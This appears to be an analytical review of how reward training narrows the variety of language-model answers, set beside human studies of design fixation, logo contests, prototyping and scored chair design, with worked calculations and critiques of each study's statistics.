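Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.2. The log-ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the more common right answer becomes more likely relative to the other even though both earn the same reward.

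The learner practises one answer more often than the other, and each success makes that answer more common. This differs from the usual explanations of design fixation because the learner hasn't forgotten the other answer and has no difficulty producing it.

In Sinha and colleagues' equation, if all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the answers' probabilities don't change, however unequal they are. The equation therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw, which is that collapse is inevitable and the ratio between the answers' probabilities grows exponentially.

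The probabilities of two equally good answers drift apart only while the model still sometimes gives a worse one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantage of a right answer equals the probability of giving a wrong one, so the drift slows as the wrong answer becomes rarer. In the example, when the wrong answer has fallen from 20% to 1%, the ratio between the probabilities of the two right answers has risen from 1.7 to about 3.7, and the rate of drift has dropped from 0.04 to about 0.006. One right answer does eventually dominate, but in the long run the ratio grows roughly as the square root of training time. It would grow exponentially only if the rate of drift stayed constant.

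The result also depends on leaving out the KL penalty. Sinha and colleagues write that their equation holds regardless of such penalties so long as the objective is expected return, but with a penalty the objective is no longer expected return alone. The penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, so under the same idealised learning the drift would stop at π*, with the right answers in their original ratio.

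Real training can reduce diversity more than this idealised version does. In one experiment, an agent on a grid could reach two end points with equal rewards, one by 35 routes and the other by 7. The researchers trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts, and added a bonus for randomness. The agent found both end points early on but soon went almost exclusively to the one with more routes. GRPO may speed up this narrowing because it divides each attempt's difference from the average by the spread of rewards in the group. That spread is small when nearly every attempt succeeds, so the updates stay large.

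### Dividing the reward by how common the answer is

Sinha and colleagues' remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the factor p in the learning rule, and the log-ratio now changes as

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (rᵢ − rⱼ) − (pᵢ − pⱼ) Σ r

where r is the reward and the last sum runs over all the answers. For the two right answers at 0.5 and 0.3, the rate is now −0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so they move towards each other. Learning settles when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward, which gives the two right answers a half each and the wrong one nothing.

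In the earlier example, where A scored 1.2, A's probability would be 0.375 instead of 0.91. The same property is a drawback when rewards are graded. A mediocre answer that scores 0.5 ends up half as likely as an excellent one that scores 1, so a hundred mediocre answers would reduce the excellent one's probability to about 2%. The method therefore suits pass-or-fail rewards best.

In practice, developers do not know an answer's exact probability, so the method estimates it from how often the answer appears in a group of attempts. Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles small enough to list every valid solution. They trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, to propose causal diagrams that fit some experimental results, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit a few observations. Any valid solution earned a reward of 1. They then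 counted how many of the valid solutions the model could produce. FlowRL is an earlier method designed to match the distribution of rewards.

| Training method | Causal diagrams | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16% | 32% | 10% |
| FlowRL | 13% | 27% | 11% |
| GRPO with inverse probability scaling | 44% | 90% | 61% |

These are large gains on tasks that suit the method, since it is easy to tell when two diagrams are the same. The gain also depends on group size. On the causal diagrams, groups of four attempts gave a recovery rate of only 18%, barely above plain GRPO, because four attempts are too few to estimate how common an answer is. The method would be harder to apply to stories. Sixteen differently worded stories would each have a frequency of one in sixteen, even if all were about a lonely lighthouse keeper, so the method would treat them as equally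 rare unless someone first sorted them by idea.

The results on drug design are harder to interpret. On one task, Sinha and colleagues found 1,478 high-scoring molecules with their method, while REINVENT, an established method, found only one in 5,000 evaluations. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and source, it found its first hundred such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The two set-ups must differ, so the size of the improvement over REINVENT is uncertain.

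### Paying more for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards so that the best policy gives varied answers. They choose the good answer with the highest probability under the reference model, then give every other good answer an extra reward of β times the difference between its log-probability and that of the chosen answer. In the first example, B would get an extra 0.07 and C an extra 0.14. A, B and C would then each have a probability of one third, which raises the effective number from 2.6 to 3.

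On the task of producing a 1 or a 2, many runs with this adjustment gave both numbers about equally often. The benefit was less clear when Qwen3-1.7B was trained on real chat requests. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.96 under GRPO to 4.14 or 4.62 with the adjustment, depending on the type of penalty, but the average distance in meaning between answers was 0.19 with or without the adjustment, down from 0.22 before training. In drug design, the adjusted rewards yielded slightly more high-scoring molecules, but no consistent gain on broader measures of how different the molecules were.

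Gai and colleagues use a similar bonus in their method, differential smoothing, which raises the reward for right answers by more when they are less likely. But it also lowers the reward for wrong answers by more when they are less likely. They reason that variety is useful only among right answers, and that spreading probability over unlikely mistakes makes a model less accurate.

Their experiments with a simpler remedy, an entropy bonus that rewards randomness in all answers, right or wrong, support this. On logic puzzles with an average of 1.5 correct solutions, the bonus reduced the chance of success within eight attempts by 9%. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, with almost 16 solutions per problem, it raised that chance by 3.4%. Differential smoothing beat plain GRPO on both Countdown and mathematics. Its gains on the mathematics tests were 0.2 to 2.9 percentage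 points for a single attempt and 0.5 to 6.7 points for 64 attempts.

### Rewarding answers for being different

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a method that rewards difference in meaning directly, whereas the methods above all adjust the reward for an answer according to how likely or common it is. During training, the model answers each prompt six times, each time under a different instruction such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a diversity reward based on how much its meaning differs from that of the most similar of the other five, but only if it passes a quality threshold set by the original model's answers to that prompt. Users can then ask for several roles to get varied answers, or leave the role out to get one ordinary answer.

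When the researchers asked for a shade of blue 100 times, Qwen3-8B named 18 different shades before this training and 40 after it. On a set of open-ended prompts, the average distance between answers rose from 0.13 to 0.48, and average accuracy on seven general tests rose from 63% to 73%. But when the model had to propose future research papers, the distance rose only from 0.16 to 0.18 and quality fell slightly. In a version that reasons before answering, diversity on a test of creative prompts tripled, but the quality score dropped from 4.9 to 3.4.

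The researchers also trained the model with only the quality part of the reward. Its answers became less varied than those of the untrained model given the same six roles, so the extra variety came from the diversity reward. Training with only the diversity part produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles.

Even the successful version may be less varied than its scores suggest. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. After training, the model named a different book in each of its six roles, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*.

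## How praise and high ratings lead designers to repeat themselves

Freelance designers in online logo contests receive scores while they work, much as a model does in reward training. Gross studied 122 such contests from the autumn of 2013. In each, a client (usually a small business or non-profit) posted a brief and a prize, then rated entries from one to five stars as they came in. The average contest lasted eight and a half days, offered about $250 to a single winner and attracted 96 designs from 33 designers.

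Clients gave five stars to fewer than 4% of the designs they rated, but more than 40% of the winning designs had five stars. Using a larger set of contests from the same website, Gross estimated that one five-star design improves a designer's chance of winning as much as 12 four-star designs or nearly 2,000 one-star designs would.

### What designers did after a high rating

Gross measured repetition with software that compares the basic shapes and outlines in two images and scores their similarity from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). In his example, two logos with a similar circular frame but many other differences score about 0.3, and two that differ mainly in their lettering score about 0.7. He compared each new entry with the same designer's best-rated earlier entry in that contest, and the average score was 0.28.

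The table shows how much more similar the entries became with each rating, compared with those of designers who had one star or no rating. The first column of figures is for designers who already held the rating, and the second gives the change when they first received it.

| Designer's best rating | Holding the rating | First receiving it |
|---|---|---|
| Two stars | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Three stars | +0.06 | +0.14 |
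| Four stars | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Five stars, no five-star rival | +0.36 | +0.92 |
| Five stars, at least one five-star rival | +0.15 | +0.50 |

On these estimates, if the bakery designer's wheat logo got four stars, she would stay a little closer to it in her next entry than she otherwise would. If it got five stars, her next entry would be nearly a copy. That effect would be about half as large if a rival also had five stars.

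The five-star figures apply only to a prize of zero, because Gross's equation lets the effect of a top rating vary with the prize. The effect of a first five-star rating falls by 0.11 for every $100 of prize money, so at the average prize it is about 0.65, which is still large. A five-star rival reverses about two thirds of that effect. Adding 0.65 to the average similarity of 0.28 gives 0.93, whereas adding the zero-prize figure of 0.92 would exceed the maximum score of 1. Gross suggests that larger prizes encourage new ideas because an original design may take more work than a variation.

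Designers rarely copied each other. They could see their rivals' entries but not which ones had high ratings, and the site banned copying. A new entry's similarity to rivals' best-rated entries averaged only 0.14. So although high ratings made each designer's own entries more alike, the contest as a whole could remain varied if different designers stayed close to different ideas.

### Whether the ratings caused the repetition

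Designers who earn five stars might have repeated themselves even without the rating, because they may tend to refine their work or recognise a good logo before anyone rates it. To address this, Gross used the timing of the ratings. Clients logged in at unpredictable times, and the wait for a rating was unrelated to how high it was, so he could compare designers who had seen a high rating with others who had not yet seen theirs.

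If designers stayed close to their best work for some reason other than the ratings, they should have done so before the ratings arrived. Gross found no sign of this. A future five-star rating had an estimated effect of 0.007 on similarity. The standard error was 0.17, so this estimate alone can't rule out an effect as large as 0.3. But when Gross controlled for similarity to designs that already had ratings, the estimates were slightly negative, which makes a large effect less likely.

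Written comments might also lead designers to repeat themselves. A client who asks for thicker lettering will probably get a near-copy of the same logo, however many stars they gave it. Gross couldn't see the comments in his main sample, so he examined another set of contests where the site had made them public, apparently by mistake. Clients in those contests commented on fewer than 8% of entries. They rarely asked for specific changes, and no more often for five-star designs than for three- or four-star ones.

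Gross concludes that five-star rivals made designers more original because of the competition itself. Another designer's five stars might also have shown that the client likes several kinds of logo, which would make a new idea seem more promising. But in that case, a second and third five-star rival should have encouraged still more originality, and Gross found that one rival had the whole effect.

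### Why repeating can be the best way to win

Gross explains these choices with a simple model. Each design has a quality, and a designer's chance of winning is

(total quality of her designs) / (total quality of her designs + μ)

where μ is the total quality of her rivals' designs. After her first entry, she can stop, submit a variation of the same quality, or try something original that may turn out much better or much worse.

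Suppose her first design has a quality of 1. A variation adds another 1. An original has a 30% chance of adding 9 and a 70% chance of adding only one ninth, so its average quality is about 2.8. These numbers are invented for illustration, but they satisfy the conditions of Gross's model. They give the following chances of winning:

| Rivals' total quality (μ) | Stop | Submit a variation | Submit an original |
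|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 77% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% | 3.5% |

In the first row, the designer should repeat herself even though an original design would be almost three times as good on average. She is already likely to win, so a brilliant new design would help only a little, and a poor one would waste her turn. In the second row, she is behind, and the small chance of a brilliant design is worth more than a safe variation. In the third, even an original design raises her chance of winning by only 2.5 percentage points, which is worth about $6 of a $250 prize, so she might reasonably stop.

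The model probably overstates the value of repetition because it treats the luck in the client's final choice as independent for each design. In the model, a near-copy helps as much as a completely different logo of equal quality, but a client who no longer likes wheat would probably reject both wheat logos.

Designers behaved much as the model predicts. Gross classified an entry as a variation if its similarity to any of the designer's earlier work was at least 0.7 and as original if it was no more than 0.3, leaving out those in between. He estimated that, near the end of a contest, a designer with a five-star rating was most likely to submit a variation and stay in the contest when she had no five-star rivals (46%), and most likely to submit an original entry and stay in when she had exactly one (52%). With three or more, the chance that her next entry would be her last approached 70%.

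This repetition differs from design fixation in the strict sense, which is unintended. A designer who couldn't think of anything else would keep repeating herself even after a rival received five stars, but many designers in these contests evidently could produce something new when they had a reason to.

The model justifies taking a risk only if original designs are better on average but less predictable than variations. Clients' ratings cannot test this properly because a designer who already has five stars cannot get a higher rating. Gross therefore paid five professional designers to rate all 316 five-star entries from 1 to 10. He excluded one who gave many of the designs very low scores. After he adjusted for how strict each of the others was, originals scored 0.67 points higher than variations on average. The professionals also disagreed more about the originals, with a standard deviation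 of 1.59 points compared with 1.34 for variations.

These results only partly support the assumption. The professionals saw only designs that had already received five stars, so the comparison leaves out any original design that the client disliked. Disagreement between judges about a finished logo is also different from the risk a designer takes when starting a new one.

### Similarities with reward training

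Both the designers and the models in the previous section build on attempts that have already been scored. Training reinforces a model's common answers most often, which makes them even more common. In a contest, a new logo has no star rating yet, so a designer who wants a safe entry will return to a design that has already earned stars.

A reward-trained model can come to favour one of two answers that earn the same reward merely because that answer was more common at the start. Designers in Gross's contests returned to the highest-rated entries, but his results do not show whether a designer with two five-star designs would further develop the one she had drawn more often.

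Competition also gives a designer a reason to take risks, because a rival's five-star rating makes another safe entry less valuable. Ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward gives a model no similar reason to look for a different correct answer, since each correct answer earns the same reward however many others the model has found.

### Getting feedback on one design at a time

The timing of feedback can affect variety even when nobody gives a score. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010) asked 33 people, none of them professional designers, to make web advertisements for a design magazine. Each person made five drafts and a final version. One group received comments after every draft. The other received comments on the first three drafts together, then on the next two together. Both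 groups had the same amount of time and the same number of comments.

The experimenters chose three comments for each draft from a list of about 50 general statements on theme, layout and surface details. Three advertising and graphic design professionals had written the list, avoiding explicit praise or criticism. Online raters then compared each person's six advertisements in pairs and scored their similarity on a seven-point scale. The average similarity score was 3.25 for people who got comments after every draft and 2.78 for those who got them in batches. One person in the first group said they looked for a good idea, improved it with each round of feedback, and so "pretty much stuck with the same idea".

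Dow and colleagues suggest that immediate comments encourage people to refine their current design, while comments on several designs encourage comparison. Eight of the 17 people who received comments one draft at a time described them as negative, but none of the 16 in the other group did. The researchers think people with one design may take a comment on it as an attack on their only option.

The difference in variety is less certain than the statistical test implies, because the researchers treated nearly 15,000 similarity ratings as independent when they all concerned the work of 33 people. The main experiment also cannot show whether people would have produced more varied designs without comments, because everyone received them.

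In a later experiment, *Prototyping Dynamics* (2011), Dow, Fortuna and colleagues separated the effect of making several designs from the effect of showing them. They asked 84 people, working in pairs, to make advertisements for a health charity. Everyone had 30 minutes before meeting their partner. Some made three advertisements and showed all of them, some made three and showed only the best, and others spent the whole time on one. Those who showed all three produced the most varied advertisements, so making three drafts was not enough by itself. Choosing a favourite before the discussion may have committed people to it.

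*Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design* reports a similar advantage for engineering tasks. People who developed prototypes in parallel explored more of the possible solutions than those who improved one prototype step by step, although most seemed unaware of the benefit.

### Comments that describe the goal

Feedback also varies in how much it reveals about what the client wants. In *An Examination of the Dynamics of Crowdsourcing Contests*, Sanyal and Ye distinguish outcome feedback, which judges an entry without giving reasons, from process feedback, which indicates what the client is looking for. Their university gives "This design is not good" as an example of outcome feedback and "I prefer a green background" as an example of process feedback (George Mason University, 2023).

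A study of almost 12,000 graphic-design contests held between 2009 and 2014 found that entries became more alike and closer to the eventual winner after process feedback, which gives specific guidance. They became more varied after outcome feedback, which gives only a verdict. Both effects were stronger when the feedback came early. The researchers suggest that guidance reduces the number of options worth trying, while a verdict alone leaves designers to guess what would be better.

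The first result supports the view that feedback pointing at a goal narrows what people design. The second seems to conflict with Gross's finding that a high rating makes designers repeat themselves, since a star rating is also a judgment without reasons. But Sanyal and Ye studied all the entries in a contest together, and these can be varied even if each designer keeps to one idea. Outcome feedback can also be negative, which gives a designer a reason to abandon her logo, whereas Gross found the strongest repetition after the highest rating. In both studies, clients chose what feedback to give, so the results are less certain than those of a controlled experiment.

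In *Effects of Convergent and Divergent Feedback on Creative Thinking*, Schut, Klapwijk and Gielen (2018) observed 24 Dutch children aged 9 to 11, in six teams, who spent seven weekly sessions designing a game or equipment for the gym of the future. The researchers examined what classmates and the client said just before moments of fixation. They identified fixation by how a team defended its idea, for example by insisting that a suggested feature was already there or that a change was impossible.

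Most of the comments before these moments were convergent, meaning they evaluated the existing idea. But suggestions for new features often failed too. When a classmate proposed a scorekeeper because players might lie about their points, the team replied that cheating was impossible and they already had a referee. Schut and colleagues think the children became defensive because the comments made assumptions about the game that nobody had checked with them.

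This observational study provides little evidence that convergent comments cause fixation. If most comments throughout the project were convergent, most comments before fixation would be too, and the researchers made only a preliminary comparison with feedback at other times. The children's fixation also consisted of their responses in conversation, so a remark would nearly always come before it.

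### Rewarding repetition and rewarding variety

Experiments with simple tasks can show more clearly whether people repeat what has earned a reward. *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (Schwartz, 1982) reports seven experiments with a total of 115 students. To earn a reward, the students had to press two keys four times each, in any order. All 70 possible sequences were equally good, but the students settled into fixed patterns. Their sequences became more varied when the rewards stopped. Students told to work out the rule behind the rewards did not develop fixed patterns.

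This looks like a human version of a model that concentrates on one of many equally good answers. A student finds a sequence that works and repeats it, leaving most of the other 69 untried. Students told to find the rule had a reason to try other sequences, because they could learn as much about the rule from a sequence that failed as from one that worked.

Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, cast doubt on this explanation. In the training stage of their experiment, some students received rewards that depended on what they pressed, while others received them regardless. The two groups became equally repetitive. Steele and colleagues suggest that people may fall into a pattern simply because they do the same task many times.

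The two studies also found different effects afterwards. Schwartz found that students who had earned rewards for successful sequences were later worse at discovering rules. Steele and colleagues found that students with either kind of training solved as many problems as students with none, and needed no more attempts.

Rewarding variety can also increase it. In *Social Control of Form Diversity and the Emergence of New Forms*, Goetz and Baer (1973) studied three preschool girls who at first built only a few different forms with blocks. In some sessions, the girls received praise whenever they built a form for the first time that day, and they built more different forms, including more that they had never built before. In other sessions, they received praise only for repeating forms they had already built that day, and they built fewer different forms. The sample was very small, but each girl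 experienced both conditions, so differences between children can't explain the change.

*Generalization Characteristics of Form Diversity and Novel Form Production Among Preschool Children* describes a follow-up with four children, whose greater variety carried over to other materials. The training combined praise with demonstrations of new forms, so praise may not have been the only cause.

Page and Neuringer ran a stricter test with pigeons in 1985. On each trial, a bird pecked eight times across two keys and received food if the sequence differed from its previous one. The birds succeeded on more than 90% of trials. In another condition, the researchers gave each bird food on the same trials as before, whatever sequence it pecked, and the sequences were less varied. Because the amount and timing of the food were the same, the extra variety in the first condition must have come from the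 requirement to vary.

Schwartz had earlier failed to get pigeons to vary in a similar task, but his version also required exactly four pecks on each key. A bird pecking at random would meet that requirement only slightly more than a quarter of the time, so the rule in effect penalised most random behaviour. When Page and Neuringer removed that requirement, the birds varied readily.

People who are required to vary their behavior may do so with as little effort as possible. When Schwartz made the students' rewards depend on varying their sequences, the students developed larger routines with just enough variation to earn the reward. The model that learned to name a different book in each of its six roles may have done something similar, since four of the titles it chose contained "night".

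### The dispute over reward and creativity

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether rewards make people less creative. As Gross describes it, Amabile, Hennessey and others hold that incentives harm creativity by displacing people's interest in the work itself. On this view, a child who enjoys drawing may take fewer risks once there is a prize for the best picture. Eisenberger and Cameron argue that rewards encourage creativity, as long as people receive them for being creative. Members of the two camps published replies to each other in 1998.

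Dozens of experiments have not settled the matter. Gross points out that the studies Eisenberger's side cites reward people for creativity, while those Amabile's side cites assess creativity but often reward the best ideas. A child has a reason to experiment if the prize is for the most unusual picture, but if it is for the best picture, she may do better to draw what she already draws well. Both sides could therefore be right about their own experiments. The studies also differ in reward size and participants' ages, and they usually rely on judges who apply their own definitions of creativity.

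More recent experiments by economists also conflict. Erat and Gneezy found that competition made people less creative in a puzzle-making task than they were with no incentive. Charness and Grieco found that strong incentives increased creativity in closed-ended tasks but had no effect in open-ended ones. Bradler and colleagues asked people for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tin can, and found that tournaments raised their scores. But people could score higher by listing more uses, so it is hard to tell whether they became more original or just more productive.

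Gross's contests do not fit neatly into either camp. The client paid for the logo it liked best, whether or not that logo was creative, yet designers with a top rating became more original when they had one strong rival. Gross suggests that earlier studies may disagree partly because they only compared competition with no competition and ignored how intense the competition was.

The dispute is only indirectly relevant to variety, because judges in most of these experiments rated how creative the work was. A person whose ideas were all unusual in the same way could outscore a person with six quite different but ordinary ideas.

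## An experiment that scored people at every step of designing a chair

Nath and colleagues had 353 participants design chairs on a computer while a score from 0 to 100 changed after every adjustment. The researchers could randomly assign which kind of score each person saw. Gross had to infer the effects of ratings from their timing, because clients in his logo contests chose which entries to rate and how highly. The chair experiment is also closer to reward training than a contest is, because a fixed formula produces the score.

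Nath and colleagues' measurements show that each person's chairs became more alike once the score appeared, although they describe participants in their abstract as "preserving diversity across designs". It is less clear how much this loss of diversity matters and whether the score caused it.

### The chairs and the three phases

Each chair had 21 settings. Nine sliders controlled the dimensions of the chair's body, arms and legs, and nine more controlled the hue, saturation and brightness of those parts. Three menus set the type of leg, the type of arm and the material. Everyone started from a plain grey chair with no arms or legs, and could save a chair or return to the starting one.

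The participants were members of the public, not professional designers, and they worked in three phases of five minutes each. In the practice phase, they designed chairs they liked. In the baseline phase, each person had one of three goals: to design cheerful, dependable or unique chairs. In the last phase, they kept the same goal and also saw a score. Nath and colleagues paid them by the hour and told them they could decide how to use the score. Participants had to save at least two chairs in each phase, and nearly 70% saved more.

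The researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning. The current chair is the state, a change to one setting is an action, and the score is the reward. Someone who cared only about the score would find the highest-scoring chair and save it over and over. Nath and colleagues note that the state should strictly include the chairs a person has already saved, because people are unlikely to repeat them. Asking people for at least two chairs probably also suggested that the chairs should differ. People therefore had a reason besides the score to keep some variety, unlike a model in ordinary reward training.

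### How the two scores worked

The goal-aligned score measures how closely a chair resembles those that other people designed for the same goal. These came from a pilot study in which 120 people designed 223 cheerful chairs, 221 dependable ones and 206 unique ones. For each slider, Nath and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the pilot chairs, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each menu, they estimated the share θ of pilot chairs that had each option. They then treated the settings as independent and multiplied the probabilities, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

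log L = Σ log N(x; μ, σ) + Σ log θ(z)

The first sum runs over the sliders, where x is a slider's position and N is the height of its bell curve at that point. The second runs over the menus, where z is the chosen option. The last step was to rescale the result to a whole number from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (log L − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Moving a slider away from the pilot average lowers log L by (x − μ)² / 2σ². Suppose the cheerful pilot chairs had an average seat width of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an average leg length of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A seat 0.2 wider than average lowers log L by 2, while legs 0.2 longer than average lower it by only 0.22. Unusual choices therefore lower log L most where the pilot designers agreed most. Replacing a material found in 60% of the pilot chairs with one found in 5% lowers log L by about 2.5.

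Only the chair with every slider at the pilot average and the most common option in every menu earns the highest possible score. But very different chairs can earn the same lower score. An ordinary chair in an odd material and an oddly shaped one in the usual material might both score 80. Nath and colleagues suggest that people's chairs may have stayed varied because the many settings allowed this freedom.

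An average can also be misleading for hue, which runs in a circle, so red lies at both ends of the slider. If half the pilot chairs were red with a hue of 0.02 and half were red with a hue of 0.98, the average would be 0.5, which is cyan. The score would then favour a colour nobody had chosen. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that their bell curves suit hue badly. They say the same of saturation, for which the pilot chairs formed two clusters. They found that the other sliders mostly had a single peak.

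The goal-agnostic score used the same formula, but with random values for every μ, σ and θ. Each person in this group got a different set, so one person's score might favour short legs and purple arms while another's favoured a wide seat with no arms. The correlation between the goal-aligned and goal-agnostic scores was 0.05. The goal-aligned score was shown to 178 people and a goal-agnostic one to 175.

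The two scores used the same formula, but one may have been easier to raise than the other. If the random standard deviations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the paper's notation suggests, about 85% of people would have had at least one slider with a standard deviation below 0.1. Such a slider counts more than 25 times as much as one with a standard deviation of 0.5. Many goal-agnostic scores would then have depended mostly on one or two sliders. The goal-aligned score, whose weights came from pilot data, probably weighted the sliders more evenly.

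### More changes, made faster

People made about 25 more adjustments in the scored phase than in the baseline phase and spent about 1.6 seconds less on each. They also worked on each setting longer before moving to another. Nath and colleagues suggest that people went from trying a wide range of controls to refining their ideas about how one feature affected the score.

Changing one setting at a time is a sensible way to learn from a single score. If someone changes the seat width and the colour together and the score rises by five points, they cannot tell which change helped. But people who work this way can make more adjustments without producing more varied chairs. Someone could move the seat-width slider twenty times and end up with almost the same chair. The researchers' statement that people "more thoroughly explored the design space" is therefore stronger than the counts of adjustments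 support.

Practice may explain some of the extra speed, since everyone had already used the controls for ten minutes when the score appeared. *Gamified Informed Decision-Making for Performance-Aware Design by Non-Experts* (Khalilbeigi Khameneh, Mostafavi and Nahmad Vazquez, 2025) controlled for practice by randomising the order of its two conditions. Its 24 participants, most of them at the University of Calgary, adjusted a building's façade once with live feedback on structure, energy use and fabrication, and once without. Over 4,292 choices, they took an average of 5.33 seconds per choice with feedback and 6.01 seconds without.

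That difference is less than half the one in the chair experiment, and it may not mean that people generally chose faster. Khalilbeigi Khameneh and colleagues conclude that feedback made decisions faster and more consistent, but the median time was longer with feedback, at 0.84 seconds, compared with 0.66 without it. A few very long pauses probably raised the average in the condition without feedback.

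### How much the scores improved

Nath and colleagues compared each person's average score in the baseline phase with their average in the scored phase. The average rose by 19.12 points in the goal-aligned group and by 9.64 in the goal-agnostic group. The researchers conclude that a score influences people more when it is relevant to the goal.

These two gains may not be comparable. The researchers scored all the baseline chairs with the goal-aligned formula, but scored the later chairs with whichever formula the person had seen. If they calculated the gains from those scores, the gain of 9.64 is an average on one scale minus an average on another. The numbers fit this reading, since the gains differ by about 9.5 points, close to the 8.4-point gap the researchers report between the two groups' chairs in the scored phase alone. The two differences should be similar if both groups started from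 about the same average on the same scale.

The gap of 8.4 points is also weak evidence of steering, because some gap between the groups would probably appear even if everyone ignored the score. The goal-aligned formula comes from chairs that people designed without any score, so unlike a random formula, it gives fairly high marks to what people tend to design.

Nath and colleagues also used the goal-aligned formula to rescore the chairs that the goal-agnostic group had saved in the scored phase. The scores went up, and the researchers infer that these people had kept working towards the stated goal. The rescoring compares two scales on the same chairs, so by itself it does not show that the chairs had improved since the baseline phase. But if the 9.64 is measured from a goal-aligned baseline, the group's gain on the goal-aligned scale must be larger than 9.64, which is more than half of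 what the other group gained with useful feedback.

In that case, at most about 9.5 of the 19.12 points came from the score being aligned with the goal rather than arbitrary. The rest could have come from practice with the controls, five more minutes of thinking about the same goal, or the motivating effect of seeing any score.

Two reports on a building-design experiment make it more plausible that useful feedback has some effect of its own. In *Interactive optimization*, Brown (2019) describes asking people with backgrounds in architecture, engineering and building science to design a large athletic centre. They used a model of the building with and without live predictions of its energy use and the amount of structural material it would need, in random order. *Design performance and designer preference in an interactive, data-driven conceptual building design* (2020) reports that the 34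 participants tended to get better predicted results with this feedback.

The chair designers' ratings also suggest that they could tell a relevant score from an arbitrary one. The two groups reported referring to the score about equally often, but the goal-aligned group found it more helpful and closer to what they expected. In written comments, some people said the score guided them or made them more confident, while others found it distracting or said it made them feel anxious or less in control. Some treated the task as a game and tried to get the highest score, and others ignored the score.

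Nath and colleagues interpret the results as showing that people were robust to reward hacking, or raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose. A random score is an easy test of this, because someone designing a cheerful chair can soon see that the score has little to do with cheerfulness. A harder test would use a score that usually tracks the goal but has a loophole.

### How much variety people lost

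For each person, Nath and colleagues calculated the mean pairwise distance between the chairs they saved in a phase. The table shows how this distance changed for all 353 people together.

| Phase | Goal | Score | Change in diversity from the previous phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Chairs you like | None | – |
| Baseline | Cheerful, dependable or unique chairs | None | −0.018 |
| Scored | Same as in the baseline phase | Shown after every adjustment | −0.057 |

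Among the 178 people with the goal-aligned score, the median change from the baseline phase to the scored phase was −0.048.

The size of these numbers is easier to judge with the Gower distance, which Nath and colleagues used to measure how close each chair was to the highest-scoring one. It compares two chairs on each setting and averages the results. For a slider, the result is the difference between the chairs as a fraction of the slider's range. For a menu, it is 0 if the options match and 1 if they don't. The researchers do not specify which distance they used for diversity, but if it was this one and all 21 settings counted equally, a mismatch on one menu would add 1/21, or about 0.048. The median loss would then be equivalent to two chairs that used to differ in material now having the same one, with nothing else changed.

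Nath and colleagues found good evidence that people's chairs generally became more alike, though there were many exceptions. They used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people by the size of their change in variety, from 1 for the smallest to 178 for the largest. The ranks add up to 178 × 179 / 2 = 15,931. If increases and decreases in variety were equally common and equally large, each would account for about half of that total. The ranks of people whose chairs became more varied added up to 3,113, about a fifth of the total.

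The researchers then compared the fall with the largest one possible, which would occur if everyone saved only copies of the highest-scoring chair. The actual fall was significantly smaller, so they concluded that the score had steered people "without collapsing exploration entirely".

This second test could hardly have come out differently. Because distances cannot be negative, a person's diversity can fall only to zero, which happens when all her chairs are identical. The largest possible fall is therefore her diversity in the baseline phase. The test statistic was 15,931, the highest value possible for 178 people, because every one of them still had some variety left. It would have been lower only if at least one person had saved nothing but identical chairs. The Think versions of Olmo 3, which lost 62% of the base model's diversity, would pass the same test.

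The size of the loss is more informative. The typical person in the goal-aligned group lost roughly a fifth of her variety, which is far from collapse but noticeable for five minutes of optional feedback. The exact share depends on what the median difference of 0.220 in the researchers' comparison with total collapse represents. If 0.220 is the median of the largest possible fall, people lost about 22% of their variety. If it is the median amount of variety they had left, the largest possible fall was about 0.268 and they lost about 18%.

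### Why the cause is uncertain

Everyone went through the phases in the same order, which Nath and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Diversity had already fallen by 0.018 before anyone saw a score. The researchers attribute both falls to the growing number of constraints, since the baseline phase added a goal and the last phase added a score. That may be right, but the last phase was also a second attempt at the same goal. Someone who had already saved a yellow chair with thin legs and a pink one with wide arms might have used up her clearest ideas for a cheerful chair and made variations of them even without a score.

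Even without feedback, the creativity of people's ideas can change with the order in which they have them. Barbot, Van den Noortgate and Said-Metwaly (2026), in *“Robust” but Tiny*, reanalysed data from 202 people who listed creative uses for a garbage bag, a paperclip and a rope, with two and a half minutes for each. Later ideas were slightly more creative than earlier ones, although the effect explained at most 3.5% of the variation. The study measured the creativity of single ideas, not how much each person's ideas differed, so it gives no reason to expect that chairs would become more alike over time. If anything, it suggests that people do not run out of original ideas within a few minutes.

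To find out whether the score caused the loss, Nath and colleagues would have needed a third group that worked through the last phase without a score. Comparing their two groups could still show whether aligning the score with the goal affects the loss. If the goal-aligned group had lost more variety than the goal-agnostic group, practice would not explain the difference, because both had practised equally. But the researchers do not report the goal-agnostic group's loss separately, and the fall of 0.057 combines both groups.

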